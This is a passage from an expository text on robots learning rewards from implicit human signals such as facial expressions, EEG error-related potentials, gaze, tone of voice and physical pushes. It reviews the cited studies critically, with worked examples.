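Some people may not react detectably when a robot makes a mistake. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people in 240 conversations with a robot that explained recipes and sometimes interrupted, rambled, left things out or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to show whether the robot had made a mistake. Software that analysed their faces predicted their answers barely better than chance, although the same system could recognise confusion in short clips of people with exaggerated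 expressions. Human raters identified only about half of the mistakes.

The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have contributed, because someone who is about to report a mistake has less reason to frown at it. But the result is consistent with the difficulty five of the six EMPATHIC authors had, and it suggests that better software alone will not solve the problem.

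EMPATHIC's mapping uses only the face. A *vision-language model*, a language model that also accepts images, could use the face and the scene together, and perhaps recognise that the observer is laughing at a friend's joke. Most tests of these models, however, still measure how well they perceive people, a step that comes before inferring reward. Parreira and colleagues mention two recent benchmarks for human-robot interaction, one on perceiving people in real time and one on social reasoning, and note that neither is mainly about detecting errors.

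Models can mislabel facial expressions. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sad face that one model labelled neutral and another labelled surprised. A correct label can also be misleading about what the person feels. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) describes people who furrowed their brows or kept still while talking to a machine, because they were concentrating or found the situation unnatural. The facial recognition system classified this as anger or disgust, but the people said they had felt comfortable and enjoyed the conversation. An agent that used such classifications as a reward would learn to avoid making people concentrate.

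### Consent and the law

Cui and colleagues obtained their participants' consent and explained the study to them afterwards. A company that sells a robot would find it harder to get both consent and natural behaviour. Some people will start to perform for the robot once they know it learns from their faces, but not telling them would mean collecting information they never agreed to give.

The EMPATHIC paper warns that a mapping may work poorly for groups of people who were rare in its training data. The paper's original observers were mostly students aged 18 to 28. It also warns that someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, infer their beliefs about sensitive subjects, and use this to make the messages more persuasive. Finally, a person who knows that a robot adapts to faces could manipulate it. Cui and colleagues give the example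 of a hospital robot learning to move through busy corridors without getting in the way.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside those settings, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings additional duties once that part of the law takes effect. It also requires organisations that use such a system to inform the people exposed to it.

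It is less clear whether a reaction mapping counts as emotion recognition. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and its preamble says that only detecting a smile or a frown does not qualify. EMPATHIC maps facial movements to a reward without labeling an emotion. Its developers could argue that it infers neither emotions nor intentions, but a regulator might reply that estimating how much a person likes an event is inferring an emotion. The answer would matter most for a sorting arm in a recycling plant, where the people watching it are employees and the ban could apply. The ban would not cover the same arm in a private kitchen, though the owner's guests might still need to be told that it analyzes their faces.

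## Error signals from the brain and the body

Someone who notices a robot's mistake but keeps a straight face may still have a reaction that electrodes can detect. Researchers have mostly looked for the error-related potential (ErrP), the brain response that follows a perceived error. It appears within about half a second and requires no action from the observer. It could therefore help determine whether the observer noticed anything and which event they noticed, both of which are hard to tell from facial expressions.

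### Recording an ErrP

An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp through electrodes in a cap. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many nerve cells. Poole and Lee compare finding one signal in it to following one voice at a cocktail party. EEG can time a change to the millisecond but is poor at showing where in the brain it happened.

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, distinguish ErrPs by how the person comes across the error:

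- a *response* ErrP follows her own slip in a task that demands quick reactions;
- a *feedback* ErrP follows a message telling her that something was wrong;
- an *observation* ErrP follows a mistake by a machine or person she is watching;
- an *interaction* ErrP follows a machine's wrong response to something she did.

A person watching the sorting arm grasp the wrong object might produce an observation ErrP. If she had just pointed to the can, the signal would be an interaction ErrP. Poole and Lee suggest that response ErrPs could mark the mistakes a person makes while demonstrating a task, so that the agent would know not to copy them.

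A single ErrP is small compared with everything else the electrodes record. *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) measured its size in a simple task. A white square appeared to the left, right or above, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. Then a cursor moved towards the square or, in another session, a small humanoid robot turned its head towards it. In about a third of the trials, the cursor or robot moved the wrong way by design. At the electrode on top of the head, whether the movement was wrong explained at most 14% of the variation in voltage for the cursor and 4% for the robot.

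The shape of the response also varies between experiments. Ehrlich and Cheng saw a positive peak about half a second after the movement began, while Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, saw a negative peak at about the same time. A decoder therefore usually needs labelled recordings of people watching errors in a similar task, although some researchers have looked for ways to avoid this calibration.

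### From voltage to reward

Ehrlich and Cheng's decoder averaged the voltage at each of 27 electrodes over nine overlapping windows, each a tenth of a second long, which gave 243 numbers. It multiplied each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, added up the results, and compared the sum with a threshold to classify the movement as an error or not.

Across 11 people, the decoder was right 90.6% of the time for the cursor but only 69.0% for the robot. A decoder trained on the cursor and tested on the robot detected only 35% of the errors. Ehrlich and Cheng advise recalibrating a decoder before reusing it in a new task.

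Other decoders give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by Kim, Shin and Lee, uses a small neural network called EEGNet:

1. A filter removes activity slower than 1 cycle or faster than 20 cycles per second.
2. The program cuts out the two seconds of EEG that belong to an event.
3. EEGNet estimates p(error), the probability that the recording contains an ErrP.
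4. The program converts this to a reward, r = 1 − p(error).

The reward is one minus EEGNet's error probability, so an error probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.1. The program multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to the task reward.

The result reflects how sure the decoder is that an error occurred, not how serious the error was. A trivial slip with a clear ErrP could receive 0.1, while a serious mistake with a faint one receives 0.4. Poole and Lee mention attempts to detect an error's severity. This would need a decoder trained on errors of varying severity, but EEGNet's training labels here were only "error" and "no error".

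### An arm trained on old recordings

Kim, Shin and Lee tested this reward on a simulated robot arm in July 2025. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting the objects in between. One version got a sparse reward, given only for success, and penalties for collisions. A second also got a dense, hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path. A third got the sparse reward plus the decoded EEG of one of 12 people. The table shows the average success rate over 150,000 training steps.

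| Reward | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Dense | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The paper calls the EEG and dense-reward results comparable, although the dense reward ended 15 percentage points ahead. Success varied widely from one test to the next, with standard deviations in the last third of 0.39 for the EEG and 0.45 for the dense reward. Still, the arm learned something with EEG but nothing without it.

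But Kim, Shin and Lee replayed recordings from an earlier dataset, so nobody watched this arm. They cite Ehrlich and Cheng's paper as the source, and in that study people watched a cursor or a robot's head. (Kim, Shin and Lee report 12 participants, while Ehrlich and Cheng analysed 11.) Kim, Shin and Lee say that people prefer an arm to keep well clear of obstacles, and that ErrPs let the agent infer such preferences. The people in the recordings never saw the obstacles, so they could not have expressed a preference about how far the arm should stay from them.

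What the result means depends on how the program chose an EEG recording for each movement. The program could have played a recording of someone watching a mistake whenever the simulated arm swung too close to the bottle. A programmer would then have had to define which movements were mistakes, and that definition would already be a hand-written reward, to which the EEG would only add noise. Or the program could have played the recordings in order, regardless of what the arm did. The reward would then contain no information about the arm's movements, and any benefit would have to come from something else, such as a change in how much the arm explored.

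Two later works do not resolve the question. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a follow-up from November, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) say that they streamed the recordings "sequentially" and that the resulting judgements were aligned in time, but they give no rule for matching a recording to a movement. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a December thesis that repeats the July results, gives no rule either. Replaying the same recordings in a shuffled order would help settle this, since shuffling should not worsen the results if the order never depended on what the arm did. None of the three works reports such a test.

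If the program did match recordings to mistakes, the experiment shows that an agent can tolerate a noisy decoder, because the arm learned even though most of the 12 decoders were 70% to 90% accurate. The experiment doesn't show that people watching the arm would have judged its movements correctly, or that their brains would have produced a usable signal for each movement.

A live version would also take a long time. In the November study, the decoder gave a judgement at each of 250,000 steps. If each judgement needed its own two seconds of EEG, one person would have to watch for about 139 hours.

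The two studies also found different best weights for the EEG. In the July study, the arm did best with the highest weight tested, 0.7. In the November study, it did best with 0.3, which raised the success rate from 0.22 to 0.37. A weight of 0.5 lowered the rate to 0.14, worse than with no EEG. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious. They had changed the reward to 0.5 − p(error) so that an uncertain decoder contributes nothing, but this only subtracts a constant. The results vary so much that some of the difference between the studies may be due to chance.

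### Learning from a live brain

Iturrate and colleagues had trained a real robot arm on live EEG ten years earlier. The arm moved between 13 positions on a transparent panel, one step left, right, up or down at a time. Twelve people watched it from two metres away. They knew the target position, which was not programmed into the arm.

Each participant first spent an average of 25 minutes watching about 350 movements, a fifth of them wrong, to calibrate the decoder. The arm then started learning from scratch. A movement earned −1 if the decoder detected an ErrP and +1 if it didn't, and Q-learning used only these rewards. The decoder was right 74% of the time. In 100 movements, the arm reached the target 12.75 times on average, while an arm moving at random would have reached it 2.32 times.

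Following an arm with one's eyes also produces voltages at the scalp, so the decoder could have learned to detect eye movements instead of judgements. Iturrate and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They had calibrated the decoder using only targets at the top and bottom of the panel, and the arm learned to reach targets on the left and right just as well. The decoder also did no better than chance at distinguishing between directions of movement that the person judged the same way.

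In the study by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, a robot had to learn what a person's gestures meant. The participant made a gesture to send the robot left, right or forward, and the robot guessed the intended movement. It received a reward of 0 if the decoder detected an ErrP and 1 if it didn't. Seven people did this with a real robot and chose their gestures freely, so nobody else had defined what each gesture meant in advance. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 90%, and the robot learned the correct meanings.

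In these experiments, the feedback came from a person reacting to what the robot had just done, so they provide evidence that the replayed recordings cannot. The tasks were much easier, though, because the robots chose among three or four movements and paused between them. A person watching the simulated arm would have to judge a continuous motion, with no clear moment when a mistake begins.

The participants also had to concentrate, even though nobody can easily produce an ErrP on purpose. Iturrate and colleagues told them to judge every movement and to keep blinks and eye movements for the rest periods. Nine other people rated the workload of watching the arm at an average of 47 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire.

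Many researchers use error-related potentials (ErrPs) to correct a mistake in progress. In *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals*, a robot sorting objects changed its choice when the observer's EEG indicated that its first motion was wrong. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, note that fewer studies have tried to reduce future mistakes. The technique has also seen little use in everyday settings. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a short review, found 13 relevant articles, all reporting laboratory work.

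### False alarms and repeated visits

Correcting an action immediately requires a more reliable decoder than learning does because, as with detectors that use faces, most alarms are false when errors are rare. Suppose that 10% of its actions are errors, and that the decoder is right 80% of the time about errors and correct actions alike. Out of 1,000 actions:

| | Flagged as errors | Not flagged | Total |
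|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged actions, or 31%, are errors. A robot that reversed every flagged action would fix 80 errors but undo 180 correct actions. The problem gets worse as the robot improves: if it makes one error in 100 actions, 4% of the flagged actions are errors.

A learner has an easier job because random mistakes average out over many attempts, as they do when software misreads smiles. In the same example, the decoder flags 80% of wrong grasps and 20% of right ones, however rare errors are overall. After one attempt, the agent has a 20% chance of misjudging a grasp. If it goes by the majority of the signals, that chance falls to about 6% after five attempts at the same grasp and about 2% after nine. This is how the arm on the panel could learn from a decoder that was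 wrong about a quarter of the time.

This only works if the agent is in the same situation repeatedly. The arm on the panel had only 13 positions and four movements. An arm that moves continuously may never be in exactly the same position twice, so it has to pool judgements from similar movements. It can go wrong if the observer would have judged those movements differently.

Averaging over more recordings also can't correct a decoder that leans towards one answer, because it only makes the skewed average more exact. When Ehrlich and Cheng applied their cursor decoder to the robot, it flagged 35% of the errors and about 14% of the correct movements. With rewards of −1 and +1, an error would earn +0.30 on average and a correct movement +0.73. An agent that considers only the immediate reward would still choose the correct movement. But an agent that looks far ahead could collect more reward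 by moving back and forth forever than by finishing, just as Fido could by pacing up and down the path.

Nor does averaging help if the observer has misunderstood the task, any more than it does with button presses.

### Blood oxygen and pulse

When part of the brain becomes more active, the blood supply to it changes. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures this change by shining infrared light through the skull. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) used fNIRS to test whether activity at the front of the brain reflects how well an agent is doing.

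The researchers recorded 25 people who either watched an agent or controlled it themselves in one of three tasks: moving an object with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft, or playing Flappy Bird. The agents that people watched started out well, but some then began to choose bad actions. To label each moment, the researchers compared the chosen action with those of ten near-optimal policies, which avoids marking an action as wrong just because another good policy would have done something else.

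Standard machine-learning models predicted these labels better than chance. A small neural network reached an F1 score of 76.7% when it only had to separate good from bad performance, and 72.2% when it also had to separate poor from worst-case performance. The F1 score combines the share of target moments a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The second result is more interesting for reward learning because a face or an ErrP has so far mostly indicated that something went wrong, not how badly. But the models did worst on the middle category, and most had trouble with people or tasks absent from their training data.

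Santaniello and colleagues have not yet used the recordings to train an agent, but they plan to try and describe the work as a first step. They labelled everything after an agent began to fail as poor performance, so a model might have detected a general change in the person's state instead of their reaction to particular actions. When participants controlled the agent themselves, the signal may also have reflected the effort of playing.

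fNIRS is also slow, because blood flow responds about 5 to 7 seconds after the event. The can-sorting arm received 200 to 280 motor commands in that time, compared with about 20 in the half-second that an ErrP takes. An fNIRS signal could perhaps serve as feedback on a whole delivery, but it could hardly be tied to a single grasp.

Heart rate and sweating also change without the person meaning to signal anything. A fast pulse indicates *arousal*, or how stirred up someone is, whether by fear or delight. A passenger's pulse might rise before a crash or when the car wins a race.

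A designer could penalize arousal so that a self-driving car learned to avoid whatever alarmed its passengers. This might be sensible for a car, because an uneventful journey is usually a good one. It would fail as a general reward, because an agent that avoided all excitement would also avoid successes that delighted people. Pulse would also give the sorting arm very little to learn from, since few people's hearts would race over a misplaced can.

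### Surprise without a verdict

An ErrP may have a similar ambiguity. *Error-related potentials in EEG signals* (Fava, Villani and Sabattini) describes ErrPs as responses to an *unexpected* action. An action can be unexpected because it is better than usual. If the sorting arm has fumbled ten cans in a row and then picks one up perfectly, the observer will be surprised, and a decoder that responds to surprise would penalize the arm for its first good grasp.

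A decoder trained on recordings in which errors are rare could partly be detecting rarity. Rare events produce a positive EEG peak called the P300 about 300 milliseconds later, which Poole and Lee associate with surprise and attention, among other things. The rarer the event, the larger the peak. The P300 falls in the same period as the positive peak of an ErrP, and errors were the rarer outcome when both live studies calibrated their decoders (11% of actions in one and 20% in the other).

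The arm on the panel provides some evidence against this. It moved at random at first, so mistakes were common, but they became rarer as it learned. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same throughout, which would be unlikely if it mainly detected rare events. But the experiment had no actions that were both surprising and good. In the sorting task, a researcher could test this by having a clumsy arm occasionally make a perfect grasp and checking how often the decoder reported an error.

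If ErrPs do depend on what the observer expects, they are closer to the advantage in COACH than to a fixed reward, since the same grasp could produce a strong response from someone who trusts the arm and a weak one from someone who doesn't. But surprise alone doesn't show that an action went worse than expected, as a negative advantage does. Some researchers have looked for a separate brain signal for success. Poole and Lee describe an attempt to use the P300 as positive feedback when a simulated robot moved towards its goal.

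An ErrP, like pressing a "bad" button, doesn't show why the person disapproved. Its precise timing helps identify the reason only if the possible reasons, such as a poor path and too tight a grip, occur at different moments.

The absence of an ErrP is as ambiguous as a trainer's silence. Poole and Lee point out that an agent can treat it as approval or as no feedback. Both live studies treated it as approval, which made sense because the participants were watching closely and knew the right answer. At home, an arm would receive the same +1 for a mistake nobody noticed as for a perfect delivery.

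## Gaze, voice and physical pushes

A "bad" button press and an ErrP both signal that the observer thinks the arm made a mistake, but neither shows which object she had in mind or where the arm should have gone. Her gaze, speech and pushes can supply some of this information. Gaze shows what she is attending to, speech can name an object or a fault, and a push moves the arm closer to where she wants it.

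### Where the person is looking

In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) recorded the gaze of 20 people as they taught household tasks to a robot. In one task, each person placed a ladle on a table that held a yellow bowl and a red plate. The instruction was to put it either to the right of the bowl or to the left of the plate, which were the same spot. A robot that saw only the ladle's final position couldn't tell which instruction the person had followed, so it wouldn't know where to put the ladle if someone moved the bowl away from the plate.

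On average, people looked longer at the object in their own instruction, so their gaze gave a clue to which object that was. This was true both when they placed the ladle by hand in front of the robot's camera and when they guided the robot's arm through the motion.

Saran and colleagues added gaze to *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers a reward function from demonstrations. The candidate reward functions give points for positions around each object, and the program scores each candidate R by

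P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R | G)

Here D stands for the demonstrations and G for the gaze recordings. P(D | R) is high if the demonstrated actions would earn a lot under R. P(R | G) penalises any R whose weights disagree with the person's gaze. If she looked at object i for longer than object j but R gives i the smaller weight, the penalty is the ratio of the two looking times. Suppose she looked at the bowl for 6 seconds and the plate for 2. A reward function that depends mainly on the plate gets a penalty of 3, and one that depends mainly on the bowl gets none. The ladle's position fits both equally well, so gaze settles the matter. (The paper sets P(R | G) equal to minus the total penalty. A probability can't be negative, so this term is really a score.)

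The researchers gave the program five ambiguous demonstrations and tested what it had learned on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. The table shows the average loss compared with the best possible placement.

| Demonstration | Instruction | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, on video | Right of the bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 | 93% |
| By hand, on video | Left of the plate | 0.036 | 0.021 | 42% |
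| Guiding the arm | Right of the bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 | 47% |
| Guiding the arm | Left of the plate | 0.081 | 0.032 | 60% |

Saran and colleagues report average reductions of 67% for video and 54% for guiding the arm. Most of the absolute gain came from cases where the bowl was the correct answer. Without gaze, the program seems to have favoured the plate, so it was already nearly right when the answer was the plate. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because each would have been just as ambiguous.

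Gaze was less useful for recognising the steps of a pouring task. It raised one network's accuracy on video from 82% to 89%, but in the other three comparisons the gain was about one percentage point or less.

The typical mistake is to read attention as approval. The penalty compares the sizes of the weights, so a long look indicates that an object matters but not whether the robot should approach or avoid it. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop may look at the laptop because she wants to avoid it. People also look at whatever is difficult. When they guided the robot's arm, their gaze switched between objects 12 times as often as in the video demonstrations, and they frequently glanced at the gripper. Novices looked at the gripper somewhat more than experts did, though the difference was not significant, and Saran and colleagues suspect that the novices were struggling to steer it.

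An observer's gaze is even harder to interpret. Saran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people watching someone else's action looked at its end point before the hand arrived. If the sorting arm reaches for the wrong object, the observer may look at that object only because she can see where the arm is going. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey lists attention as a type of guidance separate from evaluative feedback.

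### Words and tone of voice

Speech can be far more specific than gaze, but people leave a lot unsaid. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey it by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so.

A robot can make this inference by considering what else the person could have said. Suppose the observer of the sorting arm says "not the bottle", and that her only other option was "stop". The arm considers two possibilities:

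- She wants the can sorted, so taking the can is worth 2, taking the bottle −1 and stopping 0.
- She wants the arm to stop, so taking anything is worth −2 and stopping 0.

"Not the bottle" leaves two behaviours open, taking the can or stopping. If she wants the can, the two behaviours are worth 1 on average, and the remark "stop" is worth 0. If she wants the arm to stop, they average −1, and "stop" is still worth 0. Suppose she picks each remark with a probability proportional to e raised to its average value. The probability that she says "not the bottle" is then e / (e + 1) = 0.73 if she wants the can, and 0.27 if she wants the arm to stop. If both were equally likely beforehand, hearing "not the bottle" raises the probability that she wants the can from 50% to 73%.

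The calculation uses only the words, so it misses *prosody*, the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. A transcript of "oh, great" looks the same whether the speaker is delighted or sarcastic, and a sharp "no" looks the same as a mild one. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) reports two exploratory studies, one of people giving voice feedback to a reinforcement learning agent and one of audio from people demonstrating three Atari games. The studies found that prosody carries information about what is happening in the task and can improve learning when the agent also gets explicit feedback.

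This supports using tone to supplement explicit feedback, but not to replace it. Tone can reflect what is happening in a game without showing whether the player approves. A player might raise her voice when her ship narrowly escapes, when it explodes and when it clears the level. An agent that treated loudness as disapproval would wrongly penalise the escape and the cleared level, the same mistake as penalising every rise in a passenger's pulse.

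Unscripted speech also has to be about the agent for its tone to help, and groups near the coffee robot often talked about other things. Researchers have few recordings of such speech. Some people in the two datasets published by Candon and colleagues spoke without prompting, but the datasets don't include their tone of voice.

### A push as a correction

Robot arms that work near people often give way when someone pushes them, then return to their planned path. So if an arm carries a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold it down for the whole movement. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy et al., 2017) argues that the arm should treat the push as evidence that it has the wrong objective.

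Their robot scores a path by adding up features, such as closeness to the table, each multiplied by a weight. It knows the features but not the weights that the person would choose. At every time step in which she pushes, it does the following:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and the points in between shift smoothly.
2. It treats this corrected path as better than the planned one and compares their features.
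3. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

If θ stands for the weights, and Φ for the features added up over a path, the third step is

θ ← θ + α (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The rule follows from two assumptions. The first is that a correction is more likely the more it improves the reward, which favours weights that make θ · (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) large. The second is that the true weights are probably close to the robot's initial guess, θ₀, which subtracts a penalty of ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α. The first term minus this penalty is largest when θ equals θ₀ plus α times the change in features. People also prefer small pushes, but this preference doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't affect the result.

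The advantage of learning reward weights over simply remembering the corrected path is that an arm pushed away from one obstacle will also keep away from the next one without another push.

Suppose the sorting arm is carrying an open, half-full can too high above the table. The arm starts with a weight of 0 on closeness to the table and 1 on keeping the can upright, and α is 0.5. The observer pushes the arm down. The table below compares a perfect push with one that also tilts the can.

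| | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Corrected path, perfect push | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Corrected path, push that tilts the can | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| New weights, perfect push | 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |
| New weights, push that tilts the can | 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 1 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.85 |

Both pushes teach the arm to stay lower, but the second also teaches it to give less weight to avoiding spills. Three more pushes that changed the features by the same amounts would reduce the weight on uprightness to 0.4, and the observer would then have to correct a fault the arm didn't have when she started.

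In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) try to prevent this by updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.3, so the arm would adjust only the weight on closeness. But if the push had tilted the can further, reducing uprightness by 0.5, the arm would have adjusted only the weight on uprightness and learned nothing about height.

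### What happened when people pushed

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup, and people had to push the arm to keep the cup upright, near the table or away from a laptop. People used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing when the arm learned from their pushes than when it only gave way, and the learning arm followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the arm that only gave way. They didn't find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9), and one person thought a hard push sometimes switched it into another mode.

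However, the researchers chose the desired path and showed it to participants beforehand, and each task had only one weight to learn. So the study shows that people can steer a robot towards a known goal with a few pushes, but it doesn't test whether pushes reveal a person's own preferences.

Losey and colleagues first examined imprecise pushes in simulation. Their simulated person wanted a cup lower but tended to pull it towards herself as well. On average, she had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and during 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With perfect pushes, the two methods performed identically.

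The results with 12 real people were mixed. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, updating one weight at a time produced more accurate weights than updating them all. When only the height was wrong, it avoided unwanted changes to the angle's weight but learned the height's weight less accurately. People felt they had less to undo with the one-at-a-time method, but they knew which method the robot was using. They didn't push for significantly less time or with significantly less force.

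Neither method can learn about anything missing from its list of features. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the standard assumption that the robot already knows the relevant features and only needs to adjust their weights. If someone pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot has no feature for cats, it will change the weight of whatever other features the push affected, perhaps the one for the arm's height.

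The update also treats each push as separate evidence. A person may push the arm down and then twist the gripper to undo the tilt, and the two corrections make sense only together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore infers the weights from the whole ordered series. Because the method assumes that pushes are intentional, someone who accidentally bumps into the arm will also change the robot's objective.

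### Signals as choices

The methods for remarks and pushes have the same structure. In each, the robot assumes that the person could have given a different signal and tended to choose one that stands for better behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call this *reward-rational choice* and propose it as a common account of many kinds of feedback. If r is the reward function the person has in mind, the probability that she gives signal c is

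P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every signal c′ that she could have given, including c. The function ψ, called the *grounding*, translates a signal into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path but not a word or a button press. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the best option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very high she almost always picks the best option.

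To apply the formula to a new signal, a designer has to specify the alternatives and the grounding:

| Signal | Alternatives | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of two clips | The other clip | The behaviour in the chosen clip |
| A push | Every other possible push | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switching the robot off | Leaving it on | Staying still from then on |
| Pressing "good" | Pressing "bad" | What the robot did |
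| Pressing "bad" | Pressing "good" | What the person had expected it to do |

The last two rows reflect the evidence that people judge an agent against their expectations. Suppose the arm grasps the wrong object when the observer expected it to take the can. If the can is worth 2 to her, the wrong object −1, and β is 1, she presses "bad" with probability e² / (e² + e⁻¹) = 0.95. If the values were swapped, the probability would be 0.05, so one press is strong evidence that she values the can more. With β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, and the same press is very weak evidence. A designer who guesses β wrongly will make the robot far too confident or far too cautious.

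### Is a frown a choice?

People don't choose to produce an ErrP, and most don't choose to frown. Jeon and colleagues reply that a choice can reveal what someone wants even if she isn't trying to communicate. For example, an untrodden carpet beside a well-used path suggests that people have avoided the carpet, though not to inform a robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also looks for evidence in a robot's surroundings, but it uses changes that serve as corrections.

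This reply works for the carpet because walking around it was a real choice with a different outcome, whereas a frown doesn't change what happens to the can. A designer could ground a frown in the same way as a "bad" press, but the formula would then predict that people frown when things go worse than expected and smile when they go better, and the coffee robot's customers often smiled at its errors. A designer would have to use labelled examples to learn what each expression indicates, as Cui and colleagues did, and assuming that the expression was a choice would then add little. Jeon and colleagues accept that their account won't fit every kind of feedback.

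It can also fail for signals that people do choose, if the designer is wrong about the alternatives they had. Suppose the observer wants the arm 30 centimetres further away but can only reach far enough to push it 10. A robot that assumes she could have pushed it any distance will conclude that she wanted 10. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Showing people an explicit list of options would avoid the problem, but then they could only choose the best item on the list. Lowering β would not solve it, because β describes random mistakes and her short reach affects every push in the same direction.

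### Using several signals together

A shared formula makes signals easy to combine. If the signals are independent given the reward function, the robot multiplies their probabilities. In the example above, a "bad" press with β = 1 favours the can by odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. Suppose the observer also pushes the arm from the wrong object towards the can, and the robot treats this as a choice between the two objects with β = 0.5. The push alone gives odds of about 4.5 to 1, and the two signals together give about 90 to 1.

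The odds are too high if both signals come from the same mistake. For example, if the observer misidentifies the object in the gripper, her press and her push will both be wrong, but the robot will count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

Saran and colleagues' method already combines signals in this way, multiplying a term for the demonstrations by a term for gaze. Knierim and colleagues' results also concern tone together with explicit feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that, to learn from several sources, earlier robots needed either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best path. Both are awkward when someone is teaching a robot something new by hand. A simpler option is to use one signal to decide when to ask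 for another, as with the robot arm that paused to ask its users whether everything was going to plan.

A robot that can receive several kinds of feedback can decide which to ask for. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot request the kind it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

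The person's choice of signal may also be informative. If she switches the arm off when she could have nudged it, she has probably seen something worse than a can held slightly too high. But the robot has to account for which options she had, since she may have used the switch only because the arm was out of reach.

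## Learning what a signal means without labelled examples

All the methods so far require someone to know what at least some of the signals mean. A designer decides what a push means, and Cui and colleagues trained their software on faces recorded during a game whose rewards they already knew. These methods don't work for a person with her own way of showing approval unless someone first collects labelled examples from her.

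Suppose the sorting arm can take either a can or a bottle. The observer hums whenever it takes the can and clicks her tongue whenever it takes the bottle. Two explanations fit equally well:

- She wants the can, a hum means "good" and a click means "bad".
- She wants the bottle, a hum means "bad" and a click means "good".

Both interpretations predict the same sound after every action, so more observation will never show which is true. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that any task has a counterpart in which good and bad outcomes are swapped, along with the meanings of the signals. The agent receives the same feedback in both, so a method that succeeds in one must fail in the other. The paper also describes a case in which feedback contains only the situation and the agent's own action. An observer whose eyes just follow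 the gripper would give the arm such feedback.

To learn anything, the agent needs an assumption that rules out the opposite interpretation of the signal. Researchers have based such assumptions on the structure of the task and on how rarely random behaviour succeeds.

### Trying out every goal

*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that starts with a list of possible goals, one of which is the person's. She signals whether each of the agent's moves is correct, but the agent doesn't know which signals mean "correct" and which mean "incorrect". For each possible goal, it labels all her past signals with the meanings they would have if that goal were hers. Signals with the same label should resemble each other if the goal is right, while a wrong goal will usually give similar signals different labels.

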